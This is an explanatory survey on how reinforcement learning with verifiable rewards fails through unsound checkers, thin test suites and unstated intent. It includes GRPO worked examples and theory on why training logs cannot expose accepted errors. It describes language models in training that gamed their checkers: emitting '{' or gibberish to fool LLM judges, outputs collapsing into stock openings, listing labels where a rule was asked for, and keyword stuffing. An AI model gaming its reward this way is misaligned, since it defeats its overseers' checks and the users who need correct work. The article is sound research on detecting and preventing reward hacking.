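# Unsound checkers and inadequate specifications in training with verifiable rewards

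## How verifiable rewards work and three ways they fail

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming exercises with a test suite. The model attempts each task several times, the program (called a checker or verifier) accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely.

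*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave training with verifiable rewards its name. Earlier training used a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human preferences to score responses. *Tülu 3* replaced it with a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a fixed positive number if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts. For school and competition mathematics, the checker extracted the final answer and compared it with an answer key. For instructions with a constraint, such as a word limit, a small function tested the constraint. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used these rewards on a larger scale, with test suites for code. Over one training run, its model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026),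 a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on the method.

A checker is software, and it can accept work that nobody wanted, even though developers have often described verifiable rewards as hard to game. This can happen for three different reasons, and fixing one may not help with the others.

### One training step

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The checker runs the function on a dozen test lists and gives a reward of 1 if every returned value is right and 0 otherwise. Every test list happens to have an odd number of entries.

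Training starts by sampling a group of outputs from the current model. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question for *DeepSeek-R1*; this example uses eight. Two of the eight programs compute the median correctly, three sort the list and return the middle element, and three crash. Returning the middle element is correct for odd-length lists such as [9, 1, 5], whose median is 5. But the median of [1, 3, 5, 9] is 4, halfway between 3 and 5, and these programs return 5. Every test list has an odd length, so five of the eight programs pass.

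The next step turns rewards into advantages, numbers that set how strongly training pushes each output up or down. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older algorithms trained a further network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO compares each output with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

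Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the mean is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), about 0.484. A program that passes gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or about +0.77. A program that crashes gets −0.625/0.484, or about −1.29.

In the last step, GRPO assigns an output's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable in their context and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and a penalty term discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Neither depends on whether an accepted program was correct, so the update reinforces the correct programs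 and the middle-element programs in the same way.

A single even-length test list would have changed the arithmetic. Only two programs would pass, the mean would fall to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.433:

| Program | Samples | Advantage, odd-length tests only | Advantage, with an even-length test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Returns the middle element | 3 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
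| Crashes | 3 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The exact figures depend on the version of the formula. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training algorithm, notes that implementations differ in how they compute the group's standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root gives +0.72 and −1.21. Dr. GRPO, a later variant, drops the standard deviation, which leaves +0.375 and −0.625. In every version, correct and wrong programs that pass get the same value, because both enter the formula with a reward of 1.

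Dividing by the standard deviation does matter when successes are rare. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it favours questions on which nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are incorrect, because the spread of rewards is small there. If seven programs fail a harder task and one passes through a fault in the checker, the passing program gets an advantage of about +2.65, more than three times the advantage of a passing program in the earlier example. When all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). Gupta and Joshi note that such groups contribute no gradient, meaning no direction in which to change the model. If training eliminates the crashes first, a group of correct and middle-element programs therefore receives no further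 correction.

### Accepted, specified, intended

Three sets of outputs help explain what can go wrong. The accepted set contains every output that the checker passes. The specified set contains every output that meets the task as stated, which here means every program that returns the median of any list of numbers. The intended set contains every output that the person who set the task actually wants, whether or not they have said so. If the three sets were identical, the reward would measure exactly what the training was for. Problems come from outputs that the checker accepts but that fall outside the specified set or the intended set.

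**An unsound checker** accepts an output that violates the property it is meant to test. Suppose the median checker calls the function, prints the result, and then searches everything on the screen for the expected value. If all the expected values are whole numbers below 1,000, a function that just prints every whole number from 0 to 999 will pass, because the expected value is always somewhere in the output. The checker was meant to test whether the function returns the median, such as 5 for [9, 1, 5], and this function never does. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, lists accepting printed text among the short, realistic mistakes that programmers make in checkers. A checker can also be unsound because it uses a language model as a judge and a stock phrase sways the judge, or because the program under test can overwrite the test file.

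**Insufficient checks** allowed the middle-element program to pass. The checker ran each test and compared the returned values correctly, but its tests covered only part of the property, and one more list would have closed the gap. Testing normally leaves some gap of this kind, though its size depends on the tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* cites Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence, because a tester can run a program on only finitely many inputs.

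**Uncheckable intent** is harder to illustrate, because any example has to name the unstated wish. Suppose a third program returns the right median for every list of numbers. The user's data come from a sensor with gaps in its record, and the program silently drops the missing values and reports the median of the rest. The user wanted a warning. The written task doesn't mention missing values, so the program meets the specification and would pass any test in the spirit of the task. Someone could write a test for this wish once it was stated. The case counts as uncheckable intent only if nobody could have listed such wishes in advance, including wishes about keeping the caller's list in its original order, handling empty lists, and whatever else would come up in use. Some wishes are hard to test even after someone states them, such as the wish for code that a colleague will find easy to follow.

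Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". He explains that better testing tools cannot close it on their own, because they can test code against a specification, but only the user can judge whether the specification is right.

Insufficient checks and uncheckable intent are the two forms of specification inadequacy. In both, the checker's code works as its author meant it to, but the conditions it tests don't fully capture what the person wanted.

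Reward hacking overlaps with these failures but is a separate idea. In the strict sense, it happens over the course of training, as the measured reward rises while performance on the intended task falls. Suppose that after some updates the median group consists of seven middle-element programs and one correct one. The mean reward has risen from 0.625 to 1, while the share of correct programs has fallen from a quarter to an eighth. This is reward hacking, and it required no scheming by the model, only a wrong program that was common to begin with and earned as much as the correct one. People also use the term more loosely for any output that earns reward without doing the task, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) does when it calls every accepted error a hack.

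### Why an error rate does not name the failure

Studies of checkers usually report two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong output that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat them as two separate noise rates, since a checker can be prone to one and nearly free of the other. Gupta and Joshi write them as conditional probabilities. With $r^*$ for the reward that the designer intends and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward that the checker gives,

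$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde{r} = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde{r} = 0 \mid r^* = 1).$$

The false positive rate $\rho^+$ is therefore the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

False positives and false negatives can both have trivial causes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of mathematics checkers, found some that accept an expression but reject it when a full stop is added. One checker accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000, because it applies a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand even to whole numbers. False negatives slow learning by withholding reward from good work. The three failures above all involve false positives, which reward bad work.

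Six of the eight median programs are wrong and the checker accepts three of those six, so the false positive rate is 0.5. It accepts both correct programs, so the false negative rate is 0. If we replace the three middle-element programs with three that print every number from 0 to 999, and use the checker that scans the screen, the rewards, advantages and false positive rate stay the same, but the cause is now broken code in the checker rather than thin tests.

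Swapping in three programs that drop missing values also leaves the rewards unchanged, but the false positive rate now depends on how the intended reward is defined. If it follows the written task, five programs are correct and the rate is 0, but if it follows what the user wanted, the rate is 0.5 again. Gupta and Joshi concede that fixing the intended reward in mathematics "is already a choice", since a correct final answer that rests on invalid reasoning is a false positive only if valid reasoning is required. A checker can therefore appear to make no errors because the person measuring it chose a narrow definition of an error.

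Moya and colleagues divide outputs into correct responses, hacks and rejected responses, and observe that expected reward depends only on the combined probability of correct responses and hacks. More data from the same training run therefore would not show which accepted outputs are hacks. Somebody has to examine those outputs using a standard other than the checker's.

Knowing where an error entered only slightly narrows down its cause. Gupta and Joshi distinguish four entry points: wrong or incomplete reference answers; the extraction of the answer and the checker's configuration; the checker, test suite or judge itself; and access that lets the model alter the checker or its surroundings. A test suite that scans printed text and one that lacks even-length lists both belong to the third category, though they fail in different ways. Xin found a similar problem with false negatives. One checker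 lost correct answers only because it crashed while parsing them, and it accepted every correct answer it managed to judge. Another always returned a verdict but wrongly rejected some correct answers. A single figure for lost answers doesn't distinguish these two cases, although the first checker needs a better parser and the second a better comparison.

### The repair test

One objection to this scheme is that it names three failures, but its three sets have only two gaps between them. Insufficient checks must therefore fall into one gap or the other, depending on what one calls the specification. If the specification is the written task, the middle-element program violates it but is still accepted, so it belongs with the program that prints numbers. If the specification is the test suite, the middle-element program satisfies it completely and belongs with the program that drops missing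 values.

The objection has good support in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, as saying that "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". On his view, a test suite can be a specification just as a paragraph of English can, if it is used to judge whether the artefact is correct. Lahiri also counts tests as specifications, at the partial end of a range that runs up to complete formal descriptions. The objection is therefore right about the word "specification", and it would defeat the distinction between the three failures if they differed only in their labels.

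The three failures also have different fixes, so they can be told apart without relying on terminology. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong output. If the error would disappear after repairing whatever carries out the intended checks (the code, the answer key, or the barrier that keeps the program away from the test files), without changing the checks themselves, the checker was unsound. If the error would remain but someone could have added a check that catches it, the checks were insufficient. If neither repair would have worked, the intent was uncheckable.

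The program that prints every number from 0 to 999 fails once the checker reads only returned values. Testing it on twenty more odd-length lists with medians in that range would not have stopped it. The middle-element program passes even though the checker's code has no fault, and adding one list of length four to the tests exposes it.

The order of the questions matters. Suppose a program prints memorised answers to the test lists it has seen. New hidden lists would catch it even if the checker still scanned the screen, so anyone who asked about new checks first would blame inadequate tests when the fault is in the checker's code.

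Ray ran nearly this test on small Python exercises. He built a deliberately faulty checker, which accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. It accepted 26 after he made it require exact return values, and none after he also added hidden tests. By the repair test, 29 of the 55 errors came from unsound code and 26 from insufficient checks. Ray calls both a "verifier bug". This is common, and it makes it hard to tell from a paper's summary which failure the paper covers.

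Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report a larger-scale comparison in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A language model set the rewards by grading medical and scientific answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. They trained one model with a weak grader and another with a strong one, and compared the grades with those of a panel of three still stronger models. The strong grader wrongly credited far fewer criteria. Yet judges who saw no rubric still preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the strong grader. Improving the grader removed much of the unsoundness but did not fix the problems caused by what the rubric omitted. The experiment therefore separates unsound checkers from inadequate specifications, but it does not show how many of the remaining problems a longer rubric could have caught.

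Some cases are disputable even with the test. Helff and colleagues, in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), studied puzzles in which a model sees labelled examples and must state the general rule behind them, for instance that trains carrying red cars go east. The checker tested only whether the answer gave each example its right label. Some models skipped the rule and listed the labels train by train, and the checker accepted the lists. The checker could be called unsound, because it was supposed to test for a rule and accepted answers that weren't rules. This could also be a case of insufficient checks, because the checker tested labels correctly but tested nothing else. The paper's remedy was a stricter check that requires an answer to still work when the puzzle's surface details change but its logical structure stays the same, which rules out lists that name particular trains. That looks more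 like adding a check than fixing code, so insufficient checks seems the better label, but a programmer who had promised a rule checker would have some reason to call the problem a bug.

Whether a failure counts as insufficient checks or uncheckable intent can change over time. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4], and another, who wants every repeated number gone, expects [1, 3, 4]. Once someone notices that the request has two readings, a single test can specify which one the user wants. Until then, the intent exists only in the user's head. The missing sensor values are the same kind of case, and in hindsight nearly every such failure looks like a missing test. The classification should therefore depend on what the person setting the task could have foreseen, which people will judge differently.

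Xin had to make a comparable decision for every mathematics checker in the audit. For example, Xin had to decide whether rejecting an answer inside a formatting box is a defect or whether such answers fall outside the checker's stated scope. Xin calls these assignments a judgement call and published the full list so that others could contest it.

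## What developers claim about resistance to hacking

Developers usually make the claim in only a sentence or two that verifiable rewards resist hacking, while explaining why they used a program instead of a learned scorer. Some mean that there is no learned scorer to fool. Others mean that the check is objective, or that training can run longer before reward and quality diverge.

### The claim from 2024 to 2026

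In November 2024, *Tülu 3* described replacing a reward model with a "verification function" only as a simplification. Its developers also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward and advised against it only because the extra score seemed to add noise.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, first released in January 2025 and later published in *Nature*, DeepSeek explains that it kept neural reward models out of reasoning tasks because it had found them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". It also wanted to avoid retraining them. In discussing limitations, DeepSeek adds that a reward assigned by a model becomes "more susceptible to exploitation as training progresses". Both statements are comparisons, and neither says that a rule is impossible to exploit.

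Other researchers have made claims about resistance to hacking without that comparison. Gupta and Joshi cite the PRIME paper, which describes a training method for reasoning models and calls exact matching of answers unhackable. They also cite a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal that presents verifiable rewards as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

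Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known claim that verifiable rewards resist hacking. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025, he wrote that training with them uses "objective (non-gameable) reward functions which allows for a lot longer optimization". He contrasted this with earlier kinds of fine-tuning, which were short, and credited the longer training with most of that year's progress in capabilities. A month earlier, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, Karpathy had written that a task for this kind of training must let a model start again, make many attempts and receive a reward for them, but he did not list a correct reward as a requirement.

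Most statements from 2026 again compare executable checkers with learned ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey from August, ranks learned checkers below executable ones because a learned checker is a model and "can therefore be gamed". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training from November, says a program that runs tests "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can". The guide also concedes that verifiable rewards need a verifiable task, which open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't. Gupta and Joshi agree that resistance to hacking is a sound reason to choose rules, but they object to treating the checker as exact.

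### What each assertion would rule out

Even if a program leaves no learned scorer to fool, that rules out only one kind of unsound checker, the judge that a stock phrase can sway. A checker can still have bugs or be tampered with. The function that printed every number from 0 to 999 passed a median checker that had no learned part. The claim also doesn't address tests that cover too little or requirements that nobody wrote down.

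In a weak sense, a checker is "objective" if the same output always gets the same score and nobody's taste affects it. A median checker that tests only odd-length lists is objective in this sense, so weak objectivity rules out none of the three failures. Karpathy's "non-gameable" needs a stronger sense, in which the checker accepts an output only if it has the property that the task asks for. Strong objectivity would rule out unsound checkers, and also insufficient checks if that property is the whole written task, but it would not rule out uncheckable intent. Competition mathematics comes close to strong objectivity. An AIME problem has a whole number as its answer, and if the number is all anyone wants, comparing it with a correct key tests nearly everything.

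The claim about longer training is a prediction, not a description of the checker. If it means only that hacking starts later than with a learned scorer, it is compatible with all three failures. If it means that reward and quality never diverge, each failure must be either absent or impossible for the model to exploit during training.

DeepSeek's training schedule gives some support to the weaker version. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps using only rule-based rewards. For the final DeepSeek-R1, it also used learned preference rewards, but only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to hacking. The two kinds of reward covered different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

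### Limits that developers reported

DeepSeek limited its claim about resistance to hacking. It said that dependable rewards are hard to build for some tasks, such as writing. Where it had no reliable signal, it used human annotation to create examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. The claim therefore excludes many tasks whose intent cannot be checked.

Instruction following fits the claim less well, because models overoptimized the reward even though programs checked their outputs. *Tülu 3* reports that "overoptimization happens" when models are trained to obey constraints such as using given keywords. When the penalty on drifting from the original model was weak, some outputs contained nothing meaningful. A penalty ten times as strong gave mostly sensible answers, but one response to a prompt asking for the length of a pen in five paragraphs was still little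 more than the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5". The developers also chose among saved versions of the model by comparing them on separate benchmarks, rather than by reward alone, and kept one earlier than the last.

In July 2025, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues at the same institute returned to the problem in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They trained a Tülu model on a wider range of constraints. One prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and also requires certain keywords, at least 972 words and six highlighted sections. The trained model's answer repeats the keywords in bold over and over and never addresses the question about the flower shop.

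As a remedy, they brought back a reward model. If an output met its constraints, they added 1 to its reward when the reward model scored it above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. The table gives scores on IFEval, which tests familiar kinds of constraint; IFBench, which tests 58 new ones; and AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges general answer quality.

| Tülu model, 8 billion parameters | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
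|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifiable reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifiable reward and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model won back most of the lost quality, but at the cost of most of the gain on new constraints.

A company building a model for its own staff had the same problem more than a year later. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that measured accuracy on constraints rose quickly while the answers became shorter and less useful. When a prompt asked for an acrostic, the model printed only the required initials.

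The fault in these failures lay in the specification. No learned scorer set the reward, and the checkers' code seems to have worked, since the keywords and initials were there. The flower-shop case looks like one of insufficient checks, because a limit on repetition would have caught that answer. But no short program can test whether an answer is useful, which is presumably why Pyatkin and colleagues turned to a learned scorer. Doing so brought back the risk that verifiable rewards are supposed to avoid.

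### Rules against learned checkers in mathematics

*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, May 2025, revised October 2025) tests the claim on mathematics problems with short answers, where it should be strongest. The study compares rule-based checkers with language models that judge whether an answer matches the key, first on a fixed set of answers and then in training.

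The fixed set contained 8,000 answers to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labelled whether each answer matched the answer key. Two people checked 200 of the labels and agreed with nearly all of them.

Huang and colleagues ran three widely used rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong reasoning model. About 99% or more of the answers that each checker accepted were correct. The checkers did worse at recognising correct answers. The weakest accepted 86% of them on average, which is the figure that the paper's summary gives, while the other two accepted 92% and 93%. Typical casualties were an angle of 45° when the key had π/4, and a formula written out in full when the key had it in compact notation. Rejections of this kind were more common for stronger models, whose correct answers include more of the complicated ones. (Faults in the rules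 themselves are a matter for audits.)

These figures support the claim only for ordinary answers. The models that wrote the answers had not trained against these checkers, so the set contained few answers like those such training might produce.

For the training runs, Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches. A rule-based checker judged each answer first, and a language model rechecked the answers it rejected. One version used an unmodified small DeepSeek model, and another used the same model after fine-tuning on about 20,000 judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model using GRPO and had GPT-4o judge its answers to 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint.

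With rules alone, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.8% to 55.1%. Adding the original DeepSeek model raised accuracy to 58.3%, also without hacking. Part of this 3.2-point gap came from the benchmarks' own rule-based scoring, and the gap shrank to 2.0 points when GPT-4o scored the answers instead. Under both scoring methods, accuracy was lower because the rules had rejected correct answers during training.

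After about 450 iterations of the run with the fine-tuned checker, the reward jumped without a matching improvement in GPT-4o's verdicts, and accuracy on the benchmarks eventually collapsed. The model had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish. In one case, the checker's written reasoning treated the brace as a set containing 0.3, and therefore as equivalent to the correct answer, 0.3.

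This was an unsound checker of exactly the kind that DeepSeek had warned about. Yet the fine-tuned checker had been the more accurate of the two on the fixed data. To see how easily the checkers could be fooled, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of adversarial answer and tried them on about 471 problems. These are some of the results for the two checkers:

| Measure | Original checker | Fine-tuned checker |
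|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that were correct* | 68% | 73% |
| Correct answers that it accepted* | 49% | 62% |
| Fooled by phrases asserting that the answer is correct | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Fooled by empty symbols such as "{" | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Fooled by gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Reward and GPT-4o's verdicts in training | Stayed close | Parted near iteration 450 |

*On answers that the rules had rejected.

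Huang and colleagues conclude that a checker's accuracy on fixed data is a poor guide to its resistance to hacking during training. The gibberish row suggests that the adversarial test is an imperfect guide too. Gibberish fooled the original checker about twice as often as the fine-tuned one, but only the run with the fine-tuned checker ended in hacking. A weakness leads to hacking only if the model in training happens to find it and then keeps exploiting it.

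The risk of using a learned checker varies greatly with the checker. The two versions of xVerify, which give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of the adversarial answers in each of the main categories. But a general mathematics model acting as judge accepted 77.9% of wrong answers accompanied by a claim that they had been verified.

### What researchers have found since

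Later studies have mostly confirmed the danger. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 33.6% for a language model checking answers on the MATH-500 benchmark. A rule-based checker had no false positives on that benchmark but rejected 10.4% of correct answers. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that tended to reward stock openings, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". When Li and colleagues trained against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, five of ten runs on one mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

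Better judges help against hacking. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their judges on the tokens that had fooled them. This prevented the collapses, but a new search found tokens that still fooled the fine-tuned judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

None of this shows that rules resist hacking in general. Huang and colleagues' design could not have shown it, because GPT-4o only judged whether a final answer matched the key. This check would have exposed a checker that accepted gibberish, but not a wrong key or a correct number that rested on invalid reasoning. The close agreement between rules and GPT-4o is therefore evidence only about unsound checkers.

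*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026) compiled sets of decision rules into programs that compute the exact reward for both a decision and its explanation, then corrupted one stage of the reward at a time to produce seven faulty checkers. Training against one of these checkers lowered the true reward in every replication run, significantly in most. A checker that scored only the decision, as most verifiable rewards do, was no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one.

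## What theory proves about imperfect checkers

Experiments can show that a model learned to hack one checker and not another. Theory can address more general questions, such as whether every imperfect checker can be hacked and when training pushes a model towards hacking. The answers depend heavily on whether the checker's errors are systematic or random.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare a proxy reward, which training uses, with a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, it gives the probability of each output for each prompt. Write $J(\pi)$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if some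 pair of policies satisfies

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

The proxy and true rewards are hackable if a change of policy can raise the proxy and lower the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the other two, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, it never reverses the owner's preference between two fixed choices of rooms, but it can do so once the robot can act at random. For example, always cleaning only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen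 and cleaning the attic half the time gets a reward of 0.5 and is worth 1.5.

More generally, the main theorem shows that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action. If neither sum is constant and no change to the policy moves them in opposite directions, they must rank policies identically.

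This condition is strict for a checker that only passes or fails outputs, because such a checker ranks all policies the same way as a pass-or-fail standard of correctness only if both accept exactly the same outputs. Any difference therefore makes the checker hackable, apart from degenerate cases such as a checker that accepts everything. With the median checker from earlier, for example, a model that writes a correct program 60% of the time and a crashing one otherwise earns an average reward of 0.6, while a model whose programs always return the middle element earns 1 and is never correct. A checker that wrongly rejects some correct answers is also hackable, because the definition treats the checker's reward and the true reward symmetrically.

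The result still holds when the policies are limited to those that nearly maximise the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic. By contrast, a finite set of policies always allows a useful unhackable proxy if the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added that condition as a small correction. The finite case is little help with language models, because training adjusts their probabilities continuously.

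The theorem shows that an imperfect checker cannot be unhackable in this strict sense, but it does not show how likely hacking is. A checker that misjudges one bizarre output in a billion counts as hackable, even if training would never produce that output. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### When accepted errors gain ground

Moya and colleagues study where training leads a model. They assume the checker stays the same throughout training and never rejects a correct answer. They also replace ordinary training steps with gradient flow, an idealised process that continuously adjusts the model in the direction that raises acceptance fastest.

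Outputs fall into three groups: correct responses $G$, accepted errors $H$ and rejected responses $N$. Their probabilities are $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$. The acceptance probability is $p = p_G + p_H$, and the hacked share $q = p_H/p$ is the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong. The hacked share grows exactly when the log odds $z = \log(p_H/p_G)$ grow, and their rate of change is

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\,(L + B), \qquad L = d \cdot (v_G - v_N), \qquad B = q\,\lVert d \rVert^2.$$

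Here $v_G$, $v_H$ and $v_N$ are the directions in parameter space that raise each group's log probability fastest, and $d = v_H - v_G$ is the direction for errors minus the direction for correct answers. Moya and colleagues call $L$ correctness-to-hack leakage and $B$ hack bias. The hacked share grows if and only if $L + B$ is positive.

Hack bias is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so the more common they are, the more the update favours them. Leakage can be positive or negative. It is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers, which might happen when the errors look like more polished versions of correct work. If leakage is negative and larger in magnitude than the hack bias, the hacked share shrinks.

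The simplest case has one prompt and one response of each type. Each response has its own logit, an adjustable score that the model converts into a probability. Leakage is then always −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the formula reduces to

$$\dot z = (1-p)(p_H - p_G).$$

The hacked share therefore grows only if errors are already more common than correct answers. With probabilities of 0.2 for the correct answer, 0.3 for the error and 0.5 for the rejected answer, the rate is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.05.

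A growing hacked share doesn't mean that correct answers are becoming rarer. Since $p_G = p(1-q)$, their probability changes at the rate

$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\dot p - p\dot q.$$

The first term is the gain from rising acceptance, and the second is the loss from the shift towards errors. The probability of a correct answer falls only when the loss is larger than the gain. In the example, acceptance rises at 0.095 and the hacked share at 0.012, so the gain is 0.038 and the loss is 0.006. The probability of a correct answer therefore rises at 0.032.

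It doesn't keep rising, though. Solving the same equations further along gives:

| Point in training | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 60% |
| Correctness at its highest | 28.1% | 57.3% | 14.6% | 67% |
| Later | 21.3% | 76.5% | 2.2% | 78% |

Early on, the model gains mostly by shifting probability away from rejected answers, which makes both correct answers and accepted errors more likely. As rejected answers run out, the errors' lead starts to reduce the probability of correct answers, which tends to zero if the flow continues indefinitely. Someone who stopped training near the peak in correct answers would conclude that the imperfect checker had worked.

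The threshold of one half is specific to this case. Moya and colleagues also simulated a task whose answers shared features, so making one answer more likely also affected similar ones. All the runs began with two-thirds of outputs accepted. When errors made up 10% of the accepted outputs, correctness kept rising over the recorded period. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Leakage started at −1 as before, but hack bias started at four times the hacked share, so errors could gain ground if that share started above a quarter.

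Even the choice of features for the rejected answers affected the outcome. From the same 30% starting point, correctness fell almost at once with one choice and rose throughout the plotted range with another. A checker's initial error rate alone is therefore not enough to predict the outcome, even in a model this simple.

### What training records cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that monitoring training cannot be guaranteed to catch the errors a checker accepts, even with a log of every prompt, output, verdict, parameter and gradient. Their proofs compare different ways of labelling the accepted outputs as correct or wrong.

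For detection, suppose the checker gives the same verdicts in two worlds, but every accepted output is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. If training starts from the same model and makes the same random choices in both, it samples the same first output, receives the same reward and makes the same update. This repeats at every later step, so the two training records are identical. A monitor that reads only the record therefore raises the alarm in both worlds or in neither, so its rate of detecting errors equals its rate of false alarms.

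Knowing that some accepted outputs are errors isn't enough to identify which ones. If a labelling marks some accepted outputs as correct and others as errors, swapping the two labels gives a second labelling that also contains errors and leads to the same record. Every accepted output has opposite labels in the two labellings, so any guess about one is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. The chance of a mistake is therefore at least one half under at least one of the labellings.

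Because of the swap, a method that uses only the record also cannot guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers, even if it doesn't try to identify the errors. The method makes the same updates under both labellings, so an update that makes errors less likely under one makes correct answers less likely under the other.

This covers the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty limits how far the probability of errors can move. For example, if the Kullback–Leibler divergence it measures is 0.02, that probability can differ from the reference model's by at most 0.1. But the penalty doesn't control the direction of the change, and it can hold back an improvement as easily as a decline.

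These results rule out only guarantees that hold for every possible labelling, including absurd ones. Someone who knows what a median is can read the middle-element program and see that it is wrong, and that knowledge excludes the swapped labelling. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor may succeed on a particular task. Their proofs rule out a method that works on every task using rewards and gradients alone, with no outside information about what counts as correct.

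### Correcting training with audits

Audits supply that outside information by revealing whether accepted outputs are correct. The correction then adjusts each update to make the audited errors less likely.

The basic version of this push can also suppress correct answers, because both kinds of output depend on the same parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore use projected audit correction, which removes the part of the push that would change acceptance. Acceptance then grows at the rate the checker's reward alone would produce at that point, so any probability the push takes from errors goes to correct answers. They prove that errors become rarer and correct answers more common whenever the push outweighs the reward's pressure towards errors. The proof assumes that audits cover all the errors the model produces, though partial audits can work if the audited errors resemble the rest.

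They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, giving a 12-digit answer. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but a mistake among the other digits, so copying the hint earned full reward. By the repair test, this is a case of insufficient checks, since the checker's code worked and comparing all 12 digits would have caught the copying.

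Before reinforcement learning, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% had a wrong ending. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with and without audits. These are averages over five runs on new prompts:

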